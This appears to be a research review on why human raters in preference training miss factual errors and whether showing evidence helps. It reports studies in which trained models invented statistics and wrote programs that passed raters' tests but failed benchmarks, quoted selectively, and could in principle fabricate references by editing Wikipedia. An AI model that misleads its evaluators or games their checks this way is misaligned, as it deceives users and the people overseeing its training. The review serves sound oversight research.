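Wen and colleagues had screened both groups. They started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with whatever the model argued. The raters who remained approved these shares of the wrong answers:

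| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures, which Wen and colleagues call false positive rates, are the percentages of wrong answers that raters approved. In the first row, the percentage that raters did not approve fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. Even those percentages overstate how often raters recognized a wrong answer, because they include responses of "I'm not sure."

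In the first reading set-up, the share of all judgements that were wrong, including those on correct answers, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's answers had changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, or quote an irrelevant passage. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant, even when the model had made it up. In one case, the model invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as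 a reason, although the rater could have checked them against the source text.

Errors in the trained model's programs were also harder to catch. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34 per problem.

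Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training worsened the figures measured after training. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The answering model was given stories cut so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. According to them, the original researchers regard the missing information as a realistic part of the design.

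The criticism by Chandna and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training makes models this misleading. But they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters, so their criticism has much less bearing on what raters miss. Before this training, human raters who could see the source text approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. The figures from after training are still a useful measure of how raters cope with more persuasive wrong answers, however the model came to write them.

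### Raters who were told to check facts

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference ratings for an early chat assistant. Raters talked to the assistant about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one.

Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful. A separate page of detailed instructions asked raters to fact-check specific claims and warned that the assistant had no internet access and often made up websites. Bai and colleagues say they still did not expect much fact-checking, and they report, without giving a count, that raters often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. Checking a link takes a few seconds and no expertise, so raters who missed the broken links were probably not trying to check.

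The raters' pay may have been part of the reason. About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who were paid per task and so had an incentive to work quickly. The researchers had also selected raters for their writing rather than their judgement. On about 320 comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 74% in WebGPT, although the tasks were very different.

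Anthropic's reward model was trained on these ratings, and it made one of its worst mistakes on a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing and suggested Google. The other claimed to have searched the web, named a government website, and said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. Researchers had written that reply by hand, and Bai and colleagues note that it was probably unlike anything in the training data, so the example is weak evidence about the raters. It does show the kind of answer that a reward model trained on their choices can favour.

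Later researchers have tried to estimate how many of Anthropic's ratings are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that trains a reward model on all the ratings, then treats a rating as a mistake if it conflicts with the model's prediction. This reversed 25% of the ratings. The method can find careless mistakes, but it is badly suited to finding errors that most raters share, because the reward model will have learned them too. It may also reverse the ratings of the few people who checked the facts.

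All these studies used answers from models that are now several years old, so they are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. There is less reason to think raters have improved, since the unassisted raters in the 2025 study by Jain and colleagues still misjudged about a quarter of the sentences.

### Three causes, and what evidence could do about them

A rater can miss a factual error because she doesn't know the subject, she doesn't have time to check, or the writing persuades her. These causes often occur together, but the reading task that Wen and colleagues used helps to separate them. Raters didn't need outside knowledge, because groups of three to five people had established the correct answers from the same texts without a time limit. So the misses came mainly from lack of time and from persuasion. The rise in misses after the model's training mostly measures persuasion,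 because raters had the same texts and the same three minutes, and the comparison used only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong.

Evidence can most directly remedy a rater's **lack of knowledge**. A rater who knows nothing about US elections can see the mistake about the electors if the interface shows her a sentence with the correct numbers. This works for facts that someone can look up and quote, but less well for reasoning, because a quote usually can't show a non-expert whether a proof or a program is correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to collect and clean preference ratings, notes that raters may not be experts in every kind of maths or coding problem.

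Short, relevant evidence can make up for a lack of time. Having the whole 3,700-word story clearly wasn't enough for a three-minute judgement, and one good paragraph from it would have made the judgement much easier. But the rater then depends on whoever or whatever chose the paragraph. Showing a quote also doesn't change pay that rewards speed, and some raters who won't click a link won't read a quote either.

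The influence of style is the hardest to remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the training methods, still lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking, expert labels and retrieved sources. These give a rater something other than tone to judge by, but she still has to compare the answer with them.

Another result from Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters may not do this. Raters also had to mark whether an answer misrepresented the request, for example by changing a fact in the news article it was summarising. Everything they needed to check this was on the screen. They marked 5.0% of the normal answers and 2.6% of the assertive ones as inconsistent with the request, while the researchers marked 15.2% and 19.3%. Having the source text did not stop confident wording from affecting raters' judgement.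 They might have done better with a single relevant sentence than with a full article, and experiments that add selected evidence can test this. Evidence can also be persuasive in itself, as the invented statistics were, and raters may favour answers with citations even when the citations support nothing.

Asking about errors before the overall rating might also help. Hosking and colleagues compared raters who marked specific errors before giving an overall score with raters who gave only the score. In almost every case, the first group's scores tracked the marked errors more closely. This is some support for asking about facts first, but the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so the halo effect could have shaped both.

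### Errors that raters catch unaided

Raters are much better at noticing that an answer doesn't fit the question than that it contains factual errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers a model had written for an unrelated request. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Raters flagged irrelevant content in 6.3% of normal answers and the researchers flagged it in 10.2%, a much smaller gap than for factual errors.

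In the attention check, raters also marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, even though a true statement is still true under the wrong question. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. So a rater's overall impression of an answer can lead them to flag true statements as well as miss false ones.

Wen and colleagues found that raters often caught arguments that contradicted themselves and programs with obvious flaws. In some programs, raters could spot a line that would crash on unusual inputs just by reading the code. Raters also approved fewer wrong programs than wrong reading answers, possibly because running a program directly tests whether it works. However, the programmers who rated the code had more time and different skills, so the comparison is loose.

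Most of these errors are visible in the answer, or the rater can expose them with a quick test. But raters sometimes miss even visible errors, such as repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to spot. In the assertive answers, raters flagged repetition in 1.2% of cases and the researchers flagged it in 10.5%.

Training on ratings may also remove the errors that raters catch while leaving the ones they miss. After training, the model that Wen and colleagues studied argued more consistently and wrote fewer lines that would obviously crash, but it was barely more likely to be correct. The faults in its training may have exaggerated this effect. If the effect also occurs in ordinary training, raters will find fewer visible mistakes over time, and more of the remaining errors will be detectable only by checking a source or running a thorough test.

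## Does showing evidence help raters catch errors?

Testing whether evidence helps requires two groups of raters to judge the same claims, one with evidence and one without, so their mistakes can be compared. Two experiments did this. Evidence improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with no help, and by about 6 points compared with searching the web unaided, though this smaller gain did not hold up once raters had more practice. The headline figures from the earlier WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow papers don't show whether evidence helps raters, because they measure the quality of the models' answers.

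Nakano and colleagues expected references to make ratings more accurate. They also believed that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, the model they built it from. But they did not test this directly, because raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible at a glance. They don't say whether those raters had references to check. WebGPT's remaining mistakes mostly came from paraphrasing or combining its sources wrongly, and raters will probably miss those unless they compare the answer closely with the quotes.

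Menick and colleagues came closer to testing this when they swapped the quotes beside a fixed set of answers. But the dataset listed those answers as correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good quote helps raters catch a false answer.

### Sharing the work between raters and an AI checker

Jain and colleagues tested this much more directly. The Gemini sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and raters saw the full reply around each one. The golden label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. The raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and had only a short tutorial and quiz.

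The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks people had written out step by step. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 61%.

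Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the checker's judgments for the other 1,638 sentences, where it was right about 92% of the time, and left the 280 to the raters. This split raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

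The improvement is small because raters decided only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

They then tested whether assistance helped raters with those 280 sentences. This test was harder than usual because repeated runs of the checker had given conflicting verdicts on every sentence.

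### What each group of raters saw

The assistance experiment placed each rater in one of ten groups, which averaged 72 people. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output in a blue box above the sentence. Raters in every group could search the web, so the experiment compared evidence an AI system had gathered with whatever raters found themselves.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the full display with two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs. The display has four parts:

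- The search results list the checker's queries, with a short extract from each page.
- The evidence is a short list of quotes chosen from those extracts. One quote says that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and another gives 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. A third says that fresh strawberries generally contain 5 to 50 mg per 100 g.
- The reasoning compares 58.8 mg with 40 mg and calls strawberries a good source.
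- The verdict is "Accurate", with 95% confidence.

The reasoning omits the range of 5 to 50 mg. Raters who see it alongside the quotes can accept its conclusion without noticing that the quotes disagree, while raters who see only the quotes have to decide what to make of the disagreement.

### Quotes helped more than verdicts

These are the accuracy figures for three of the ten groups on the 280 uncertain sentences:

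| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Jain and colleagues also give the unassisted group's accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits their breakdown.

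The group with search results and quotes never saw the checker's verdict, so for them the last two columns only separate the sentences the checker judged correctly from those it didn't. Where the checker was right, quotes raised accuracy by 8 points, probably because it had found what a reader needed. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without assistance, which could easily be chance. The quotes behind a wrong verdict may have been incomplete or hard to interpret, but there was no sign that they made raters less accurate.

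Search results alone gave 68.7%, hardly better than no assistance. This suggests that picking out useful quotes mattered more than running the search, although the difference between 68.7% and 73.3% was not statistically significant.

The main result, a 6-point gain from quotes, is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The p-value was 0.023, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if quotes had no effect. But the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

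The 6-point gain is also in accuracy, not in the hit rate, so some or all of it could come from fewer false alarms.

### Why verdicts led to over-reliance

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did better than any other group on sentences the checker judged correctly, but much worse than raters with no assistance on sentences it judged incorrectly. The benefit and harm nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain of 2.5 points that was not statistically significant.

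A rater who sees a list of quotes has to reach her own conclusion, and in doing so she may notice that something doesn't fit. If she is given a verdict instead, she can submit a rating without reading further. Jain and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that this is often a rational trade-off, in which people accept advice when the effort of checking it seems to outweigh the benefit.

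The reasoning may also make a verdict more convincing. On sentences the checker got wrong, raters who saw only the overall verdict did somewhat worse than the unassisted group, but the drop was not statistically significant. The drop was significant when the verdict came with either the reasoning or a confidence score.

Raters who saw the checker's verdict and confidence score followed too many wrong verdicts, which is surprising because the checker's confidence was low on all 280 sentences. The interface displayed the score with a note that raters could treat it as the likelihood that the checker was correct. It also displayed warnings in several places that the information could be misleading.

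Verdicts might work better on easier sentences. If the accuracy rates in the table held there, raters with verdicts would overtake raters with quotes once the checker was right on about 74% of sentences. But both groups would then be about 75% accurate, barely better than the checker alone, and on even easier sentences the checker would beat both. The rates would change somewhat with easier material, but this suggests that verdicts help raters most when the checker alone would do about as well or better.

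Jain and colleagues also tried showing two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This "debate" version avoided over-reliance, but raters scored 64.9%, the lowest of any group. It contained twice as much text as the next longest version, so many raters may have ignored it. The checker also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, which makes this a weak test of debate in general.

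### The gain shrank with practice and bonuses

Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotes to get enough ratings for majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining them with the checker's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted raters did the same job.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of quotes. The unassisted ratings came from the first round of experiments, while the ratings with quotes came from a later round open to earlier participants. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher accuracy.

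A further round gives a fairer comparison, because assisted and unassisted raters came from the same pool of practised raters and worked at about the same time. The unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time on the uncertain sentences, slightly better than the less practised raters had been with quotes. Showing quotes no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, reduced it to 70.0%.

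Raters may have learned how to search, or the better ones may have been more likely to return. People could also take part in more than one version, so some of the unassisted raters may have picked up good habits from the assistant. In any of these cases, a company that uses the same raters for months might gain less from quotes than a company that keeps hiring new raters.

In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters an extra hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. These raters scored 72.4% with quotes and 68.9% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raters offered the bonus still followed wrong verdicts.

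### Passages compared with AI explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared showing people evidence with giving them no help. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Each of the 80 participants, split into five groups of 16, judged 20 claims.

People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and to 74% with a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) based on the same passages. Reading the explanation took about 1 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages.

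On average, then, the explanation looks like the better tool. But ChatGPT reached the wrong conclusion on 22% of the claims, and accuracy on those claims was very different:

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
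| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Since people could only answer "true" or "false", 35% accuracy means they agreed with a wrong explanation 65% of the time. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, common answers were that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted a passage, and that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

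Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but it is consistent with what happened to raters who saw Jain and colleagues' checker give a wrong verdict next to its quotes. Showing evidence may not keep raters from accepting a wrong answer if that answer is beside the evidence and easier to use.

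When people instead saw explanations for both sides, they mostly chose the more convincing side, and a false argument can be very convincing. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he was third, and some people believed it.

People who rejected a wrong explanation usually did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where a judge died and was buried, then gave details showing the claim was true. Raters often catch this kind of error even without evidence.

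The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. Raters can also draw the wrong conclusion when evidence is missing. For example, one participant saw both the passages and a correct explanation for the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven, but still marked the claim as true.

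People who saw passages were also overconfident. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. They were more confident than people who saw only an explanation, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Giving more weight to confident ratings would therefore keep some of the mistakes that evidence leads people to make.

The gain was larger in this study partly because the comparison group had no evidence to work from. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters could search, so their baseline already included some of the benefit of evidence. This study's claims were also written to mislead, while Gemini's sentences came from ordinary replies.

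In both studies, however, evidence helped much more on items where an AI system had used it to reach the right answer. Si and colleagues found a gain of 18 points on those items and 5 on the others, while Jain and colleagues found gains of 8 and 2.5 points. Evidence therefore helped little when the AI system was wrong, which is when a company would most like an independent human judgement.

### When raters do their own searching

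Searching online can make misinformation seem more credible, so giving raters a search engine instead of ready-made evidence may also have drawbacks. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They ran five experiments in which people in the United States judged popular news articles, and they used professional fact-checkers' judgments of the same articles to establish which were false or misleading.

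In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random group of people to search online before deciding. This made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true, a 19% relative increase. In the second, each person judged an article, searched, then judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves.

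A third experiment used the same articles three to six months after publication, when there had been more time for fact-checks to appear, and still found the effect, with an increase of 6.6 points. For articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets covered heavily, the increase was 6.7 points.

Aslett and colleagues think part of the cause is "data voids", topics on which search engines find little reliable information. Low-quality sites often copy one another's stories and repeat the same unusual phrases. A reader who searches for one of those phrases gets several pages that seem to confirm the false article. In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results, and those who saw lower-quality sources were more likely to believe false articles.

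Searching doesn't always have this effect. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 viewers' average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. These viewers doubted the content before they searched, which may help explain the different result.

The readers in the news experiments resemble raters in some ways. Both are often ordinary people working online for modest pay, and the fifth experiment recruited from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic also found most of its early raters. A rater who copies a phrase from an AI answer into a search engine searches the way those readers did.

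However, somebody had published each false news story, and other sites may have repeated it. When a language model invents a date or a statistic, usually no pages repeat the invention, so a search is more likely to find the correct fact or nothing. A search is more likely to mislead the rater when the model repeats a popular misconception, or when it has a search tool and took its claim from an unreliable page that the rater also finds. Many of the news stories were also political, and readers may have wanted to believe some of them.

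So the news experiments are a poor guide to how often searching will mislead raters of AI answers. But they are a reason to tell raters which sources to trust, and to test a search-based interface on false claims that appear to have some support online.

### The effect of layout without evidence

Interfaces that show evidence often also change the layout, for example by splitting an answer into separate claims, and some of the benefit could come from the splitting. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that splits up answers but adds no outside evidence.

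DxHF uses GPT-4 to break two answers into short claims and shows them in parallel lists. It fades the claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The original text stays available. In the main experiment, 160 people used both DxHF and an ordinary side-by-side display to choose the more helpful answer, making five comparisons with each.

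Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, a statistically significant difference. The improvement rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded people who had rated themselves fully certain. People took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

But "accuracy" here means choosing the same answer as the original rater in Anthropic's early preference data. Those raters did little fact-checking, so their choices are a weak guide to the facts. If someone using DxHF noticed a false claim and rejected an answer that the original rater had preferred, that would count as a mistake. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. The experiment used only ten questions, so one or two of them could have greatly affected the result.

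The study doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, either, because DxHF also fades and links claims. Shi and colleagues removed these features one at a time in a smaller test with 36 people, each of whom made three comparisons with each version. People chose correctly in 72 of 108 comparisons (66.7%) with the full interface, 71 (65.7%) without the links and 68 (63.0%) without the fading. These differences are too small to show much about the effect of either feature.

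Layout can therefore change which answer people choose, even with no new facts on the screen. This doesn't show how much it helps them catch factual errors. One participant also warned that isolated claims could be misleading without the whole answer. A true sentence can lose a qualification when software splits it into claims, and two true sentences can imply something false when read together.

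Measuring the effect of quotes separately from the effect of splitting answers would require four groups: whole answers with and without quotes, and split answers with and without quotes. Jain and colleagues' experiment made part of this comparison. Every group judged a single sentence, so the difference the quotes made did not come from changing how much of the answer raters had to judge.

### The order of the questions

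None of these experiments tested whether asking about factual support before preference makes a difference. Participants in the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Si and colleagues judged facts but never chose between two answers. DxHF's users chose between answers without first marking whether each claim was supported. In the main WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow procedures, raters assessed factual support before making their final choice, so the results can't show what would have happened with the order reversed.

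The closest evidence concerns a different sequence, in which people make an initial decision before seeing an AI system's advice. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that this could reduce over-reliance on the advice. Committing to a judgement may make people less likely to abandon it when they read something persuasive. If so, a rater who has already marked a claim as unsupported may be less swayed by the rest of the answer. But the pressure to be consistent could also lead her to stick to a hasty "supported" rating when a later sentence gives her reason to doubt it.

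In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, one group of raters marked errors and the other didn't. The extra attention involved in marking errors could alone explain the result, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the order of the questions matters.

A fairly simple direct test would show two groups of raters the same pairs of answers with the same quotes, and some of the answers would contain known errors. One group would judge support before preference, and the other would do the reverse. Researchers could then compare the groups' hit rates, false-alarm rates, and how often they preferred the false answer. How often they preferred it matters most for training, because a rater can spot an error and still prefer the answer that contains it.

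## Why can a supported answer still be false?

Raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to one set of questions as supported and plausible, but they judged only 22.2% of the same answers to be both truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues reported this result as a warning that a quote can support a false answer.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. They wrote questions such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception.

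### Two ratings of the same answers

In the first set-up, raters used GopherCite's usual interface, with the quote beside each answer. In the second, raters saw the answer without its quote, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, so they didn't have to do outside research. They judged whether the answer was truthful, meaning literally true of the real world, and informative, meaning it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

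| | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |
| Gopher, the original model, without quotes | Not applicable | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |

At least about 37% of all answers were supported and plausible but not truthful, which is more than 60% of the supported and plausible answers. These figures are minimums because they assume that every truthful answer was also supported and plausible.

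GopherCite was also truthful less often than Gopher, the model it came from, almost entirely because it gave fewer evasive answers. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's, because Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to always answer directly. The two models gave truthful and informative answers about equally often, so learning to quote sources didn't help on these questions.

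The second set-up partly measures agreement with TruthfulQA's lists, so a true answer that wasn't on them may have failed. The questions are also unusually likely to draw out false answers, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the gap on ordinary questions.

### How "wings" passed

One TruthfulQA question asks what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the drink's slogan as "it gives you wings". The answer was rated plausible and supported, but not true.

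A rater could tick both boxes. "Wings" is a reasonable reply in conversation because many people know the advert, and the word appears in the quote. But the quote supports only a claim about a slogan. GopherCite's instructions ruled out answers the rater knew to be false, so "wings" should have failed. The raters' comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true. Menick and colleagues say their training data didn't deal with cases like this, so their checks on rating quality hadn't revealed the problem.

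Quotes from fiction can also support false answers. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of Guy Montag, the fireman in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quoted sentence doesn't show that it describes fiction, and the page title shows this only to a rater who knows the book. Raters did reject some answers of this kind. When GopherCite treated a joke article about palm reading as factual and told the user "you are a heartless pig", they marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported.

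Someone could defend "wings" as a joke answer to a joke question, and similarly harmless answers may account for some of the gap between 59% and 22%. This defence is weaker when a user might act on the answer.

Menick and colleagues also argue that the format rewards supported but false answers. Suppose GopherCite had said that Red Bull doesn't give you wings. It would have needed a quote, and probably nobody has published a page saying so, so the rater would have left the "supported" box empty. If the rival answer was "wings" and she ticked both of its boxes, the rules would require her to prefer it, and the reward model would learn from her choice.

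The myth that people use only 10% of their brains is different because writers have debunked it. GopherCite found one of their articles and correctly answered "all of it". A quote requirement therefore works better against popular myths than against claims so silly that nobody has published a denial. The requirement is also less likely to push the model toward a false answer when another true answer is easy to quote. GopherCite could have answered "caffeine" and cited a list of ingredients.

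Menick and colleagues suggest that future work search for these cases with deliberately difficult questions and let the model argue from common sense when there is nothing to quote. They didn't test either remedy. WebGPT's rules were closer to the second, since its raters accepted common knowledge without a reference. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. These higher scores don't show that the common-knowledge rule works, because WebGPT also had a different base model and search method, and Nakano and colleagues cut its answers to under 40 words for the test.

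### Sparrow's correctness audit

To see how often Sparrow was right in ordinary conversation, Glaese and colleagues collected 200 dialogues in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups. Half were with Sparrow and half with a baseline language model that had instructions and sample dialogue but no search results and none of Sparrow's extra training.

Some of the paper's authors then rated the replies themselves. They first checked each claim against general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring any evidence on the screen, and chose from "false", "mostly false", "unsure", "mostly true" and "true". They then judged separately whether the evidence was enough to verify the reply. They did not consider whether the reply answered the question.

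The authors rated about 80% of Sparrow's replies as true or mostly true. They rated 63% as fully true, compared with 44% of the baseline's. The paper gives margins of four to five points for these last two figures, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap can't be attributed to evidence alone, because Sparrow's training differed from the baseline's in other ways.

Glaese and colleagues were judging their own system, and they could have recognized which system they were rating from the evidence beside Sparrow's replies. They also left out replies they were unsure about, which may have removed some of the hardest claims to check. They call the audit small-scale and say it isn't hard to deliberately get incorrect answers from Sparrow. They published the transcripts and both sets of ratings, so other researchers can count how many replies had supporting evidence but were false.

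The 80% is close to Sparrow's supported and plausible rate of 78% only by coincidence. A reply can pass either test and fail the other, and the two figures come from different conversations and raters. The audit also covered replies without evidence.

Still, the audit and the TruthfulQA result are compatible. For ordinary factual questions, the top search results are often right, so a supported answer is often true. A supported answer is less likely to be true when the pages are wrong, the quote leaves something out, or the question has no settled answer.

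### Unreliable sources

A model can quote a source accurately and still repeat the source's mistakes. One TruthfulQA question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", which Nakano and colleagues present as an example of quoting an unreliable source.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" suggests that WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3, its base model, because Bing filters its search results and the instructions called for trustworthy references. The paper also suggests that WebGPT sometimes failed on TruthfulQA because its training questions, mostly from Reddit, were so different from the benchmark's.

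GopherCite drew on whatever pages Google returned, and its developers took no specific steps against untrustworthy ones. Sparrow's developers did not investigate whether its sources were trustworthy either, and they did not block forums. Glaese and colleagues say that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical and financial answers, and even stereotypes. They give this as one reason Sparrow still broke its rules on stereotypes and medical advice when people tried to make it.

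Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sites would not fully solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list would cover every claim a user might ask about. A list would also not prevent the "wings" answer, since the page about Red Bull was accurate.

As another remedy, WebGPT asked raters to judge each source's trustworthiness, although they could usually skip this step. Nakano and colleagues recommend that developers pay close attention to source ratings if they train on deliberately difficult questions. WebGPT did not compare raters who judged the sources with raters who didn't, so its results can't show how much the step helped.

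Rating a source can also be as hard as checking the claim. A rater who knows nothing about nutrition may not be able to tell a reliable health site from an unreliable one. Menick and colleagues therefore suggest giving raters AI help with judging sources, but they did not test this idea either.

### Selective quotation

Even when every quote is accurate and comes from a good source, the selection can mislead. Suppose only two of ten trials of a supplement found a benefit. A model answers "Trials have found that this supplement works" and quotes those two. A rater who checks the answer against the quotes will mark it as supported, because she can't know about the other eight trials. Menick and colleagues give a similar example of a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that other researchers couldn't replicate it.

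Nakano and colleagues say their own procedure encourages selective citation, because raters judge an answer by the references the model chose. The reward model also receives only the question, the answer and those references, so leaving out contrary evidence doesn't lower an answer's score. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, because Menick and colleagues deliberately gave it the quote but not the rest of the page, to match the information the raters had.

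Best-of-n sampling can make the problem worse. Suppose only 5% of a model's attempts to answer the supplement question quote just the two favourable trials. Across 64 independent attempts, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will be one-sided in this way. If raters tend to find confident, one-sided answers more convincing than balanced ones, the reward model will probably select it, even if the model that wrote it had no intention to deceive.

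A model with more access to the web could create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model ever did it by chance. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow links.

It is less clear how much selective quotation happened in practice. Nakano and colleagues see early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question for each of about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. For the moon landing, these were "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" They then fact-checked the answers from three sizes of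 WebGPT, and counted an answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims were hard to verify.

The affirming questions tended to produce more inaccurate answers, but the researchers say the experiment was too small for firm conclusions. All three models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. The researchers measured the answers and didn't look for evidence the models had left out. A search for why the government faked the moon landing may return only pages by people who believe that it did, and the model could then repeat a false claim without having left out any better evidence.

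### Contested claims

Sometimes an answer quotes only one side of a question on which people disagree. Menick and colleagues treat this as a special case of selective quotation. They add that a model can mislead by presenting a majority opinion as fact.

WebGPT's answers to "What does a wedding look like?" are a mild example. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from one version of the model. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight said there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included at least one typically Western detail. A rater could find good support for every sentence in such an answer and still miss that it describes only some weddings.

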